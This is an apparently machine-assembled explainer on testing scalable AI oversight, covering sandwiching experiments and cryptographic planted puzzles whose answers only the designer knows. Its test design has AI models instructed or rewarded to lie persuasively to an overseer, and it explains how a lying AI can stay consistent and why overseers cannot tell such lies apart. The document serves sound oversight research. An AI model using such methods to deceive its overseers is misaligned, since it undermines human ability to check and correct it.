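# Testing AI oversight with planted problems that the overseer cannot check

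## Testing an overseer on questions it cannot check

Scalable oversight is the part of AI safety research that studies how to supervise AI systems on work the overseer cannot fully check. The overseer may be a person, another AI model or a fixed procedure. Developers train AI systems partly by rewarding answers that a judge approves. *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (2026) warns that as tasks get more complex, the people doing the training may no longer be able to verify the answers efficiently, in which case they may also be unable to verify that the system behaves as they intend. Researchers have proposed several remedies, including debate, in which AI models argue opposite sides of a question in front of a weaker judge. As of October 2026, there was no documented case of a leading AI company using such a method in production, according to *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks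 from Automated AI Research* (2026).

Oversight methods are hard to test because they matter most on questions whose answers nobody can check, where nobody can tell whether the overseer was right. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) points out that people struggle, by definition, to evaluate work that needs scalable oversight. *Evaluating Oversight Robustness with Incentivized Reward Hacking* concludes that experimenters therefore cannot study oversight directly on the tasks they care about. If an overseer approves a million lines of AI-written code and nothing goes wrong for a year, the overseer may have judged well, or the code may contain a flaw that has yet to surface.

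So a test has to use questions whose answers somebody knows and the overseer does not. The older approach gets those answers from experts.

### Sandwiching

Ajeya Cotra proposed the expert-based approach in 2021 under the name sandwiching, and *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) reported a first trial of it. The name refers to the AI model's place between two groups of people: it knows more about some subject than the non-experts and less than the experts. The non-experts try to get reliable answers from the model using the oversight method under test, without help from the experts or their writings. The experts grade the result at the end. In the standard example, people with no medical training try to get a language model to give only sound medical advice, and clinicians check the advice afterwards. If a method passes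 often enough, on enough subjects, people might eventually trust it without experts checking the results.

Bowman and colleagues ran a relaxed version, using published answer keys instead of live experts and plain conversation as the oversight method. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions from high-school to professional level, people working alone averaged 57%, the model at its best scored 66%, and people who could talk to the model averaged 75%. Experts would score an estimated 90%. On a reading task that allowed five minutes to answer questions about a 5,000-word story, the corresponding scores were 49%, 67% and 77%.

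These results are encouraging, but when the participants' pooled answer on MMLU carried the highest possible confidence, it was still wrong about one time in five. Bowman and colleagues also excluded two of their ten participants, who had beaten the model without any help. That choice was defensible, because a sandwiching experiment needs non-experts who know less than the model and experts who know more, but it shows how narrow the usable range of model ability is.

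Even the gain from 66% to 75% may have little to do with oversight. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, reanalysed the data and found that on MMLU, participants were less likely to be right when their conversation with the model went beyond a single turn. This is what we would expect if people answered the questions they knew and otherwise accepted the model's answer. A person doing that will beat both the unaided person and the unaided model without ever spotting a false answer. Harder questions may also lead to longer conversations, so the pattern suggests this strategy but does not prove it. Such a gain depends on people knowing things the model does not, and there are fewer of those things with every new model.

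The hardest questions are becoming less useful as well. GPQA is a set of very hard science questions from late 2023. At the time, PhD-level specialists scored 65% on it and the best model scored 39%. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) reports that models passed the experts within roughly a year. A tester can still use the experts' answer key, but a mismatch with the key is poor evidence that a strong model is wrong. In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026), Ansari, Sun and colleagues had physicists trace the source of apparent errors on six physics benchmarks. Of the 308 faults they classified, 19 were the model's, 95 were correct answers that the grading procedure had rejected, and 194 were defects in the question or its reference solution. One question omitted a convention, leaving two possible readings that gave energies differing by a factor of four.

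On four of the six benchmarks, the physicists looked only at questions that a leading model had apparently failed on every attempt. These figures therefore describe the cases an oversight test depends on, where the AI's answer differs from the key, rather than answer keys in general. A tester who trusted a wrong key would have marked an overseer as fooled for accepting a correct answer.

Sandwiching is still possible in some domains. *EuroExec* (2026) put 413 questions about executive decisions at European companies to six leading models, and the best model solved about half, compared with more than 90% for human experts. *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026) applies the design to software and measures a method by how far non-expert supervision falls short of expert supervision. Specialists who cannot name the right answer can often rule out wrong ones, and *Towards Scalable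 Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (2025) uses this to evaluate models without an answer key. But the executive questions took more than 4,000 hours of expert time, and a rubric score for a business decision is less definite than a right or wrong answer. To say without qualification that the AI asserted something false and the overseer believed it, a tester needs questions with definite answers, and those are the questions on which experts have lost the most ground to models.

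### A truth that the designer makes

The alternative is to create claims whose truth the tester already knows. In *DeepFact*, Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) did a modest version of this to measure how well specialists check the claims in long AI-written research reports. They took real sentences from such reports, altered them to introduce an error, and mixed them in with the claims the specialists were checking. Confirming that their own change had introduced an error took little expertise. They also included some well-supported claims as hidden tests, because otherwise a specialist who rejected everything would have scored perfectly. The specialists held or were working towards PhDs, checked claims on subjects in which they had published, and knew that there were hidden tests. They judged 60.8% of the hidden claims correctly.

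But an expert with more time could have found those errors, and a better AI overseer might too, because the evidence is in the published literature. To test a much stronger overseer on questions it cannot answer, the tester needs questions designed to be hard. Cryptographers have long made such questions. In Quanta Magazine's *The Researcher Who Explores Computation by Conjuring New Worlds* (2024), the computer scientist Russell Impagliazzo distinguishes problems, which may be posed by someone who doesn't know the answer, from puzzles, which somebody designed with an answer in mind. Cryptography relies on hard puzzles because they separate the people who know a secret from everyone else.

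A test built on such a puzzle has three roles. The designer builds the puzzle around a secret and so knows the answer. The AI gets the secret from the designer in at least some rounds and makes a claim about the puzzle. The overseer sees the puzzle and the claim but not the secret, and may question the AI and use computers or other AI models. The overseer can know the rules, including that some claims are false, as long as it does not know which ones.

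In a sandwiching experiment, the person who holds the truth has to know more than the AI, but a puzzle designer needs only a laptop and a source of random numbers. The AI may be far more capable than the designer in every other respect. Progress in AI would therefore ruin the test if it produced a way to solve the puzzles, but not merely by overtaking the experts.

Since the designer decides what the AI is trying to do, the test can also be adversarial. The designer can train a model to get something past the overseer that the designer can verify is bad. If the model fails, and the task takes much the same skill as the harm the designer fears, then the model probably could not get that harm past the overseer either. *Evaluating Oversight Robustness with Incentivized Reward Hacking* applies this to sandwiching by rewarding a model for scoring well with a flawed overseer and badly with a reliable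 one.

### One test from start to finish

The designer's program picks two prime numbers at random, each about 300 digits long, one ending in 3 and the other in 7. The program multiplies them and shows everyone the product but keeps the primes secret. The question is whether the smaller prime ends in 3.

For example, 221 is 13 times 17, and its smaller prime ends in 3. The number 161 is 7 times 23, and its smaller prime ends in 7. Both products end in 1, as does any product of a prime ending in 3 and a prime ending in 7, so the product's last digit doesn't show which ending the smaller prime has. Anyone can factor 221 by trial division. The test assumes that nobody can factor a 600-digit product with the computing power the overseer has, and that the last digit of the smaller prime can't be found without finding the primes themselves.

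Next, the designer gives the AI both primes and checks that it can use them, for instance by asking it, outside the test, for the last digit of the smaller one. Suppose the digit is 7. In some rounds the AI, which is instructed to mislead the overseer or rewarded for doing so, says that the smaller prime ends in 3 and backs this up with a page of confidently argued number theory. In other rounds it makes a true claim with the same confidence.

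The overseer must accept the claim, reject it or abstain, and the designer compares the verdict with the record. Accepting the false claim is the failure the designer is looking for. Rejecting a true claim wastes good work. A sensible scoring rule also penalizes abstaining, but less than either error.

The overseer should ask the AI for the primes. A computer can multiply two 300-digit numbers almost instantly and soon confirm that both are prime. Since every whole number breaks into primes in only one way, the AI has no other pair to offer. It can either give the real primes, which exposes the lie, or refuse, which looks suspicious.

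The designer can make the round harder by forbidding the AI to reveal the primes, whether its claim is true or false. A refusal to reveal them is then no evidence either way, and the overseer has only the product and the page of number theory. It may find a flaw in the argument, but the claim could still be true. If the overseer has no other evidence, it should abstain. If it accepts the claim because the page reads well, the designer can prove that it made a mistake, which nobody could do with the million lines of code.

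### Finding, checking and hiding

Asking for the primes works because checking an answer can be far easier than finding it. The two primes are a certificate, a short piece of evidence that lets anyone check a claim quickly. "Quickly" here means that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the question. NP is the class of yes-or-no questions for which every "yes" has such a certificate, and coNP is the class for which every "no" has one. The question about the smaller prime belongs to both, because the same two primes settle it either way.

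An overseer cannot easily check the answers to many questions about an AI's work. *A Personal View of Average-Case Complexity* (Impagliazzo, 1995) gives the example of deciding whether a circuit computes the function in its specification. One input with a wrong output proves that it does not, which puts the question in coNP, but nobody knows a short certificate that would prove in general that a circuit is correct. Checking that code contains no back door is a similar problem. Someone who finds a back door can show it to others, but an AI that truthfully reports that there is none may have no proof to offer. A test that reproduces this difficulty needs two kinds of puzzle that look alike: planted instances, which contain a hidden structure, and null instances, which do not.

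The puzzles also have to be hard on average, not only in the worst case. A type of problem is hard in the worst case if every fast method fails on some instances, which may be rare. It is hard on average, for a given way of generating instances, if every fast method fails on a substantial share of the instances generated. A designer wants that share to be nearly all. Impagliazzo explains the difference by imagining a schoolteacher, Grouse, who wants to embarrass the young Gauss in front of the class. In one imaginary world, hard instances exist but are difficult to find, so Grouse might spend a week looking for a problem that takes Gauss a day to solve. In another, Grouse can easily generate hard problems but cannot solve them either, so a designer in that world would know no more about the answers than the overseer does.

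The designer needs hard puzzles that come with their solutions, and Impagliazzo shows what that requires. The recipe for making them can be treated as a function that turns random choices into a puzzle. Anyone who could reverse the function could recover the random choices from the puzzle, and then use them to get the solution. The recipe must therefore be a one-way function, which is easy to compute but hard to reverse for almost all inputs. Multiplying large primes is a familiar candidate. According to *Average-Case Complexity*, a survey of the field, no cryptographic task is possible unless one-way functions exist. Their existence is a conjecture, so the tests depend on an unproved assumption.

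For some problems, the hardness of the worst instances is linked to the hardness of random ones. *Mathematical foundations of modern cryptography* describes a technique that converts any instance of a problem into a collection of random instances, whose solutions together yield the solution of the original. So if the worst instances are hard, the random ones cannot all be easy.

A trapdoor is a secret that makes a hard problem easy for whoever holds it. In the example, the primes are both a trapdoor and a certificate, but a certificate settles only one claim, while a trapdoor lets its holder answer many questions that no one else can. The designer gives the AI a trapdoor so that it has an advantage over the overseer.

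Two kinds of instance are indistinguishable if no computation within a stated budget can tell them apart much better than guessing. A judge's advantage is how much more often it gives a particular answer for one kind than for the other. For example, a judge that says "3" for 51% of the products whose smaller prime ends in 3, and for 50% of those whose smaller prime ends in 7, has an advantage of one percentage point. When two kinds are indistinguishable, an overseer that works within the budget and looks only at the puzzle can't do much better than guessing, so it has to learn anything more from the AI.

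A false statement from that AI may be a lie, a bluff or a mistake, and the designer can often tell which by controlling what the AI knows. A lie is a false statement by an AI that has shown it knows the truth, like the one that reported the digit correctly outside the test and then told the overseer something else. A bluff is a confident statement by an AI that does not know whether it is true. If the designer withholds the primes, an AI that states the digit just as confidently is bluffing, even if it happens to be right. A mistake is a false statement that the AI believes, as when it has the primes but misjudges which is smaller.

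Bowman and colleagues saw participants accept false claims that sounded confident and plausible, but they could not tell from their design which of the three they were seeing. The choice of defence depends on which it is. Their participants found it useful to reset the conversation, ask the model about each answer option separately as a true-or-false question, and look for inconsistent answers. That should help against a bluff, since an AI that guesses afresh each time may well contradict itself. But a lying AI that has the primes can stay consistent through any number of resets by reversing the true answer every time.

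## How to build a puzzle whose answer only its maker knows

Most puzzles of this kind are built the same way. The designer flips a fair coin. If it lands heads, the designer picks a secret at random and builds a planted instance around it. If it lands tails, the designer draws a null instance of the same form and size. The designer publishes the puzzle but keeps any secret and the result of the flip private. The AI makes a claim about how the coin landed, and the overseer has to decide which way it did.

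Feldman, Perkins and Vempala (2013), in *On the Complexity of Random Satisfiability Problems with Planted Solutions*, analyse this recipe for logical formulas. They count a method as successful if it names the result of the coin flip correctly at least two-thirds of the time. That is an advantage of one-third, because with a fair coin the share of correct answers is one-half plus half the advantage. A test of an overseer needs a stricter standard, since an overseer that can reach two-thirds without the AI has already learned a good deal about the answer.

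The recipe can fail in two ways. A null instance may contain the structure by accident, which makes the designer's record wrong. Each family of puzzles therefore needs a calculation showing that such accidents almost never happen. Planted instances may also differ from null ones in ways the designer did not intend. For example, a program that hides something in the first few rows of a table has to shuffle the rows before the table is published. Many published generators have failed because of subtler differences.

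### Squares modulo N

Arithmetic modulo N keeps only the remainder after division by N. Let N be 77, the product of 7 and 11. The number 4 is a square modulo 77 because 2 × 2 = 4. It has other roots, such as 9, because 9 × 9 = 81, which leaves remainder 4. The number 6 is not a square modulo 77 because no whole number has a square that leaves remainder 6.

Anyone who knows the two primes can check this quickly. A number that shares no factor with 77 is a square modulo 77 exactly when it is a square modulo 7 and modulo 11. The squares modulo 7 are 1, 2 and 4, and the squares modulo 11 are 1, 3, 4, 5 and 9, so 4 is on both lists and 6 is on neither. A prime hundreds of digits long has too many squares to list, but anyone who knows the prime p can raise the number to the power (p − 1)/2 and divide by p. The remainder is 1 for a square and p − 1 for a non-square. With p = 7, 4³ = 64 leaves a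 remainder of 1 and 6³ = 216 leaves a remainder of 6.

The Jacobi symbol also identifies some non-squares without requiring the primes. It is the product of +1 for each prime modulo which the number is a square and −1 for each prime modulo which it isn't, but a fast method computes it from the number and N alone. The symbol of 2 is −1, because 2 is a square modulo 7 but not modulo 11, so anyone can tell that 2 is not a square modulo 77. The symbol is +1 both for 4, which is a square, and for 6, which is not a square modulo either prime. The puzzle therefore uses only numbers whose symbol is +1. Of the 30 such numbers below 77, 15 are squares.

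These puzzles are easy to generate if both prime factors of N leave remainder 3 when divided by 4, as 7 and 11 do. The designer picks a random r that shares no factor with N, computes the remainder when r² is divided by N, and flips a coin. On heads, the designer publishes that remainder. On tails, the designer publishes N minus the remainder, which is never a square but always has symbol +1. For N = 77, r = 2 and heads give 4, while r = 15 and tails give 6, because 225 leaves remainder 71 and 77 − 71 = 6. Every square is equally likely on heads, and every eligible non-square is equally likely on tails, so the planting method gives no extra clue to the answer.

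The best known way to answer the question without the primes is to factor N. In 1982 Shafi Goldwasser and Silvio Micali used this problem to build an encryption scheme in which squares and non-squares stand for the two values of a secret bit. The designer can reuse one pair of primes for any number of rounds by drawing a new r each time.

### Pseudorandom strings

A pseudorandom generator is a program that stretches a short random string, the seed, into a longer string that no feasible computation can tell from random bits. The designer flips a coin. If it lands heads, the designer draws a 128-bit seed and publishes the generator's 256-bit output, and if it lands tails, the designer publishes 256 truly random bits. Everyone has the program and must decide whether it produced the string. Anyone with the seed can check by running the program again and comparing the output with the published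 string.

A random string has at most a 1 in 2¹²⁸ chance of being one of the program's outputs, because the program has at most 2¹²⁸ possible outputs and there are 2²⁵⁶ strings of that length. If the generator is well designed, the overseer can do little better than try every seed, and each extra bit in the seed doubles that work. The seed proves that a string came from the program, but there is no comparable proof for a string that did not.

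A generator based on a one-way function that Oded Goldreich proposed in 2000 can put the structure into the string. It computes each output bit from only a few seed bits, whose positions the designer chooses at random and publishes. One possible rule takes five bits, adds the first three to the product of the last two, and outputs 0 if the total is even and 1 if it is odd. With the seed 101101, an output bit computed from positions 1, 2, 4, 3 and 6 is 1, because 1 + 0 + 1 + 1 × 1 = 3.

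Some rules make the seed easy to recover. If a rule only adds bits, its output gives a system of linear equations, which a computer can solve by Gaussian elimination, removing one unknown at a time. Multiplying two of the bits prevents that. But if the output is correlated with one or two of the bits the rule reads, other methods recover the seed from a number of output bits only proportional to the seed's length, as Feldman and colleagues recount. Designers usually combine a sum with a non-linear part that acts like random errors, according to Ghosal, Hair and colleagues (2026) in *Using the Planted Clique Conjecture for Cryptography*.

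### Noisy linear equations

Random errors alone can also hide the secret. Suppose the secret is a list of 200 bits. Each equation gives the sum of a random set of those bits as even or odd. The designer publishes 1,000 equations, after changing each answer with probability 10%. In a null instance, every answer is a coin flip. The task is to decide whether some list of bits satisfies nearly all the equations. Cryptographers call this problem learning parity with noise, or LPN.

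Whoever has the secret can count the equations it violates, which will be about 100 in a planted instance and about 500 in a null instance. The probability that at least one of the 2²⁰⁰ possible lists violates 100 or fewer of a null instance's random equations is below 1 in 2³⁰⁰.

If the equations had no errors, Gaussian elimination would find the secret immediately. With 200 unknowns, an attacker can pick 200 equations, hope they are all correct, solve them and test the result on the rest. At a 10% error rate, about one choice in 1.4 billion is free of errors. A computer can easily try that many, so 200 unknowns are too few. With 1,000 unknowns, the odds fall below 1 in 10⁴⁵. Cleverer attacks combine equations to cancel unknowns, and a designer has to allow for those too, but can still finely adjust the difficulty by changing the number of unknowns and the error rate.

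Learning with errors, or LWE, replaces bits with whole numbers modulo some q and adds a small random error to each answer. Someone with the secret can subtract the correct answers from the given ones and see only small differences. In a null instance, the differences are spread over the whole range.

In sparse versions, each equation contains only k of the n unknowns. Ghosal and colleagues note that these become easy once there are about n^(k/2) equations. They also describe a different kind of secret, from earlier work by Applebaum, Barak and Wigderson. This secret is a small set of equations whose left-hand sides cancel when added, so their right-hand sides add up to the sum of their errors. If the set has 20 equations and the error rate is 1%, that sum is even about 83% of the time in a planted instance and half the time in a null one. Someone who knows several such sets can tell the two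 apart without knowing the solution.

### Planted cliques

A clique is a group of points in a network that are all linked to each other. To make a null instance, the designer takes n points and flips a coin for each pair to decide whether to link them. To make a planted instance, the designer does the same, then picks k points at random and adds every missing link between them. The secret is the list of k points, and the question is whether the network contains a clique of that size.

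The hidden clique has to be larger than any that arises by chance, but small enough to escape fast algorithms. *Multiple Planted Structures Below √n* (Mosievskiy and Reyzin, 2026) puts the largest natural clique at about 2 log₂ n points and reports that no efficient method is known for finding cliques much smaller than √n. For n = 10,000, these limits are 27 and 100. The formula overestimates the lower limit at this size, since the exact expected number of 22-point cliques is less than 0.01, so natural cliques stop at about 21 points. A designer might therefore choose a hidden clique of k = 60 points.

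Two attacks limit how large the planted clique can be. The first counts each point's links. In a 10,000-point network, each point has about 5,000 links, give or take 50. Membership in a 60-point clique adds about 30, too few to stand out from the ordinary variation. Membership in a 500-point clique would add about 250, so an attacker could find the clique by listing the points with the most links. The second attack, by Alon, Krivelevich and Sudakov, searches the whole table of links at once and succeeds when the clique size k is at least a constant times the square root of n, the number of points.

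But a puzzle inside the window can still be easy to solve in practice. An attacker can guess a few members of the clique and keep only the points linked to all of them. In the example, four points that all link to one another belong to the hidden clique about once in 13 million tries. After a correct guess, about 620 outsiders and the 56 other members remain. Because 56 is well above the square root of that total, which is 26, the hidden clique is now easy to find. An ordinary computer can easily run 13 million of these small searches. The general version of this attack tries every set of about 3 log₂ n points and takes n^O(log n) steps. This is quasipolynomial, which means it grows faster than any fixed power of n but far slower than an exponential.

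A larger network makes the clique harder to guess but takes more storage. With a million points and a clique of 100, guessing members in this way takes more than 10¹⁹ tries, and the table of links fills about 60 gigabytes, up from 6 megabytes. The formal conjecture is also weaker than a designer would like. Ghosal and colleagues state it with an advantage of up to one-third, so an overseer could name the coin correctly two-thirds of the time.

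There is still substantial evidence that large instances are hard. Mosievskiy and Reyzin proved that one broad family of methods cannot rule out several separate hidden cliques whose total size is well below the square root of n. They also proved that another family cannot detect a close variant. A designer could therefore split the hidden points among several cliques without making them easier for these methods to find.

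### From networks to tensors

The guessing attack led Liu, Qiao and colleagues (2026), in *The planted tensor problem over finite fields*, to look for a structure that might be exponentially hard to find. They replace the network with a tensor, here a list of square matrices (tables of numbers). Each matrix turns a pair of vectors into a single number. They hide a subspace, a set of vectors closed under addition and scaling, in which every pair of vectors gives zero under every matrix.

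The designer first draws about n/log n random n × n matrices with entries from a finite number system of q elements. For a planted instance, the designer sets the top-left d × d block of every matrix to zero, then hides the zeros by applying the same random change of coordinates to all the matrices. Anyone who knows the hidden subspace can undo the change. For a null instance, the designer skips the zeroing step, and the largest subspace that gives a zero block has dimension about 2 log n, which matches the size of the largest natural clique.

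Guessing is much harder with a tensor because there are many more small subspaces than small groups of points. The attack that takes n^O(log n) steps on a network takes q^O(n log n) on a tensor. But Liu and colleagues found a polynomial-time method that recovers the subspace when d is at least n/2, and a way to detect it when d is only slightly smaller. They conjecture that for d = n/C, with some constant C of at least 3, both finding and detecting the subspace take exponential time. If so, a tensor can be far smaller than a network that offers the same security.

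Their experiments add little evidence that the puzzle is hard. Solving it as a system of polynomial equations took 41 seconds on a laptop for n = 6 and d = 3, and the solver could not handle larger cases. But they had proved the d = n/2 case easy by another method, so the slow run reflects the weakness of the solver. When they supplied many correct entries of the solution, the solver handled n = 90 and d = 30 in about seven minutes, but guessing those entries would take more computation than the attack they already had. The tensor problem is also new, unlike planted cliques, which researchers have studied for decades.

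### The traces that careless planting leaves

In the clique example, an overseer can get some evidence of planting by counting links. Planting 60 points adds about 885 links to a total of 25 million. The total varies by about 3,500 from one random network to another, but an overseer that guesses "planted" whenever the count is above a suitable cut-off still has an advantage of about ten percentage points. The designer can remove this difference in the count by making links slightly more likely in null instances, although other statistics might still differ.

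Logical formulas show how serious such traces can be. In the 3-SAT problem, a formula consists of many clauses, each with three true-or-false variables. A clause might require that x is true, y is false, or z is true, and any one of these satisfies it. The problem is to determine whether some assignment of values to the variables satisfies every clause. The obvious way to plant a solution is to pick an assignment at random and keep only the random clauses it satisfies. To make a null instance, which has no planted solution, the designer keeps every random clause. Random formulas with more than about 4.27 clauses per variable almost certainly have no solution.

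Jia, Moore and Strain (2005), in *Generating Hard Satisfiable Formulas by Hiding Solutions Deceptively*, explain what goes wrong. A clause with three variables can take eight forms, because each variable can appear either plain or negated. The hidden assignment rules out only the form it would make false. Across the other seven, each variable appears in the form that matches its hidden value four times and in the opposite form three times. An overseer can therefore guess each variable by choosing the value that satisfies more of the clauses it appears in. With six clauses per variable, this gets about 73% of the variables right, and an ordinary search program can work from there.

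They removed the bias by making a clause less likely the more of its requirements the hidden assignment meets. Each additional requirement met multiplies the clause's probability by 0.618, the golden ratio minus one. This changes the shares of clauses with one, two and three met requirements from 43%, 43% and 14% to 57%, 35% and 7%, so each requirement agrees with the hidden assignment exactly half the time. The solver Survey Propagation solved carelessly planted formulas with 10,000 variables up to 5.6 clauses per variable, but on balanced formulas it failed at 4.25, the same point as on random ones.

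Factors below 0.618 gave formulas that Jia and colleagues call deceptive, in which a variable's wrong value tends to satisfy more clauses than its right one. These were even harder for the local search program WalkSAT. But they would make a poor test of an overseer, because one that knows the recipe can guess each variable's right value by choosing the one that satisfies fewer clauses.

### Quiet planting

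In *Hiding Quiet Solutions in Random Constraint Satisfaction Problems*, Krzakala and Zdeborová (2009) call a planting quiet if the planted instances have the same properties as random ones, apart from the hidden solution. Their main example is graph colouring, where points joined by a link must have different colours. The designer colours each point at random, then adds random links only between points of different colours.

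Colouring suits this method because no colour is special. In a sparse random network, each point has every colour equally often across the valid colourings, and planting preserves that balance. Up to a certain average number of links per point, the planted and random networks become equivalent as they grow. In experiments with 100,000 points and five colours, a search program did equally well on both. Above an average of 16 links per point, a standard method found the hidden colouring by itself. With three colours, there is no range of links per point in which the puzzle is hard.

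Their calculations did not cover logical formulas. *Reweighted belief propagation and quiet planting for random K-SAT* (Krzakala, Mézard and Zdeborová, 2012) extended them to these formulas by adjusting the clause probabilities. For probabilities of the form that Jia and colleagues used, the paper's condition gives the same factor, 0.618. The resulting formulas match random ones when the number of clauses per variable is low enough. The argument uses methods from statistical physics that are widely trusted but not fully proved.

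Where planted and random instances are equivalent, the random ones have solutions too, so a yes-or-no question about whether a solution exists always has the answer yes. To avoid this, the designer must add enough constraints to make the random instances unsolvable, but the two kinds are then no longer equivalent. For five colours, this leaves a range below 16 links per point in which Krzakala and Zdeborová could not find the planted colouring with any of the solvers they tried. For 3-SAT, the factor 0.618 leaves a statistical trace of the hidden assignment, which meets any two requirements of a clause together 19% of the time, compared with 25% by chance.

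Feldman and colleagues measure this kind of trace with a number r, the size of the smallest group of positions in a clause that shows any bias. Careless planting has r = 1, and the golden-ratio version has r = 2. They give an algorithm that finds the hidden assignment from about n^(r/2) clauses, ignoring logarithmic factors, and prove that no method relying on statistical summaries of random clauses can find it with substantially fewer. For clauses of length k, r can be as high as k. With n = 10,000 variables and r = k = 5, about 100,000 clauses are enough to determine the solution in principle, while the statistical methods need about 10 billion.

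To reach r = k, the designer makes the number of met requirements odd in every clause. An odd number cannot be zero, so the hidden assignment satisfies every clause. Any k − 1 positions also look random. But each clause's oddness condition is a linear equation, so Gaussian elimination, which is not a statistical method in this sense, solves the whole formula. The designer prevents this by adding a few errors, which turns the puzzle into the noisy linear equations described earlier. In 3-SAT, every clause can stay satisfied despite the errors. If 70% of clauses have one met requirement, 10% have two and 20% have three, then a tenth of the equations are wrong, and the pair statistic is 23.3%, much closer to 25%.

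Ahmadi, Banihashem and colleagues (2026) showed how to hide many solutions at once in *Quiet Planting for k-SAT, Multiple Solutions of Arbitrary Geometry*. They require an odd number of matches within several overlapping groups of positions, and choose the groups with an error-correcting code, a scheme for keeping messages distinct. A code for messages of t bits, with codewords of length k that differ in at least r places, allows up to 2^t − 1 solutions, which stay hidden from statistical methods up to about n^(r/2) clauses. For example, a well-known code with k = 7, t = 4 and r = 3 allows 15 solutions, hidden up to about n^1.5 clauses. A single solution in clauses of the same length could stay hidden up to about n^3.5 clauses, so planting more solutions can make them detectable with fewer clauses. These formulas also need added errors, because Gaussian elimination would otherwise solve them.

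### Formulas made from multiplication

Random formulas don't resemble most practical problems. *Planted-solution SAT and Ising benchmarks from integer factorization* (Hen, 2026) makes structured ones by writing out the multiplication of two primes in binary. The digits of the primes are the unknowns, and the digits of their product are given. Simple logical rules describe each step of the multiplication, including the carries. For 143 = 11 × 13, the last binary digit of the product is 1, so both factors must end in 1. The next digit is also 1, so the factors must differ in their second-to-last digits. Such deductions reduce the 168 variables to 29 and the 552 clauses to 102, and a solver has to find the values of the remaining variables.

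The same puzzle also has a spin-glass version. A spin glass is a model of a disordered magnet with many spins, each pointing up or down. Its energy depends on single spins and on pairs of spins, and the problem is to find the arrangement with the lowest energy. In Hen's version, each logical rule becomes an energy term that is lowest when the rule holds, so the primes give the lowest total. Encoding 143 this way takes 41 spins. A tester can give the same problem to a logic solver and a physics-based optimizer and check both answers against the same primes.

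Hen tested two leading solvers, Kissat and CaDiCaL, on primes of 8 to 27 bits. The typical running time roughly doubled with every extra bit and reached about 10,000 seconds at 27 bits. These times are useful for measuring the solvers, but the answer can be found much faster without one. Anyone can read the product off the original rules, and a laptop can factor a product of two 27-bit primes within seconds by trying divisors. Primes of about 1,000 bits would be too large to factor this way, but the puzzle would need about a trillion variables, because the number of variables grows as the fourth power of the primes' length. The size of a conventional multiplication circuit grows only as the square of the length, so it would be a better starting point.

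The benchmark also lacks null instances, because every formula has a solution. Replacing the product with a prime would not provide a useful one, because computers can quickly recognize primes. A designer could instead multiply two primes of unequal length, chosen so that they don't fit the two sets of unknowns in either order, and ask whether the formula has a solution.

### Choosing among the families

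For a first test, squares modulo N and pseudorandom strings are the safest choices. The planting leaves no known trace if the designer follows the recipe with a reliable generator, and the designer can make the puzzle harder without making it unwieldy. Networks and formulas look more like real search problems, but there are more ways to get the planting wrong.

| Family | Secret | Question | Best known attack | Can the designer tune the difficulty? |
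|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squares modulo N | The two primes | Is this number a square modulo N? | Factor N | Yes, with longer primes |
| Pseudorandom strings | The seed | Did the program produce this string? | Try every seed, if the generator is sound | Yes; each extra bit doubles the work |
| Noisy linear equations | The solution, or equations that cancel | Does some solution nearly fit them all? | Combine equations to cancel unknowns | Yes, with more unknowns or larger errors |
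| Planted clique | The members of the clique | Is there a clique of size k? | Guess a few members, then search their shared links: n^O(log n) steps | Only slowly; hard instances are very large |
| Planted tensor | The hidden subspace | Do all the matrices vanish on a subspace of dimension d? | Try small subspaces: q^O(n log n) steps | Probably, but the problem is new |
| Planted formulas and spin glasses | The hidden assignment or arrangement | Can anything satisfy every constraint? | Statistical methods with about n^(r/2) clauses; Gaussian elimination if there are no errors | Yes, with clause length, clause number and planting weights |
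| Formulas from multiplication | The two primes | Do two factors of the given length exist? | Read off the product and factor it | Yes, but Hen's formulas grow as the fourth power of the length |

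## What an overseer can learn from an AI that knows the answer

In every family of puzzles, an AI makes a claim about a puzzle that the overseer cannot solve. An honest AI can support some of these claims with evidence that a lying AI could not produce, but it can only assert the others. The designer needs to know which kind of claim a test uses, because a bad score can mean that the overseer was careless if such evidence was available, or that the task was impossible if it wasn't.

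### An AI that offers only its word

Suppose that in every round the AI says the instance is planted and argues for this persuasively. The claim is false when the instance is null. Let a₁ be the share of planted instances for which the overseer accepts the claim, and a₀ the share of null instances for which it does. A good overseer has a₁ near 1 and a₀ near 0, so the gap a₁ − a₀ measures how well the overseer separates true claims from false ones.

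Two assumptions bound this gap. The first is that no program within the computing budget can distinguish the instances with an advantage greater than some small ε. The second is that some program M can write the AI's messages from the puzzle alone. For persuasive prose, M could be another copy of the AI that never received the secret.

Now combine the parts into a judge. The judge takes a puzzle, runs M to get a message, shows both to the overseer and repeats the overseer's verdict. If the overseer asks questions, M answers them. The judge uses nothing but the puzzle, so its advantage is at most ε. But its advantage is the same thing as the overseer's gap, and therefore

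a₁ − a₀ ≤ ε.

If ε is one percentage point, an overseer that accepts 90% of the true claims also accepts at least 89% of the false ones. With equal numbers of each, it is right at most 50.5% of the time. Being more suspicious can lower both rates, but the rate for true claims will still exceed the rate for false ones by at most one percentage point.

The budget has to cover the overseer and M together, which is rarely a problem. Even if the two perform 10²⁵ operations between them, they could not come close to trying all 2¹²⁸ seeds (about 3 × 10³⁸) of a pseudorandom string.

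Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff (1989), in *The Knowledge Complexity of Interactive Proof Systems*, defined indistinguishability using a judge like the overseer, who receives a sample from one of two sources and answers 0 or 1. They note that giving the judge many samples from the same source makes no real difference. Solved examples don't help the overseer with the puzzles either, because it can make as many as it likes by following the public recipe. Solved examples that include the AI's messages could help, because they could show the overseer how this particular AI writes when it lies.

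In *What Lies Beyond Perception*, a paper on evaluating AI systems, Mahran (2026) proves in one line that a judge must give the same verdict on all inputs it cannot tell apart. This is a simpler version of the ceiling, but it is of little use here. An overseer can read every digit of two numbers and see that they differ, so it can still give different puzzles different verdicts. It can't compute which of the two numbers is a square, and only the version with a computing budget accounts for this limit.

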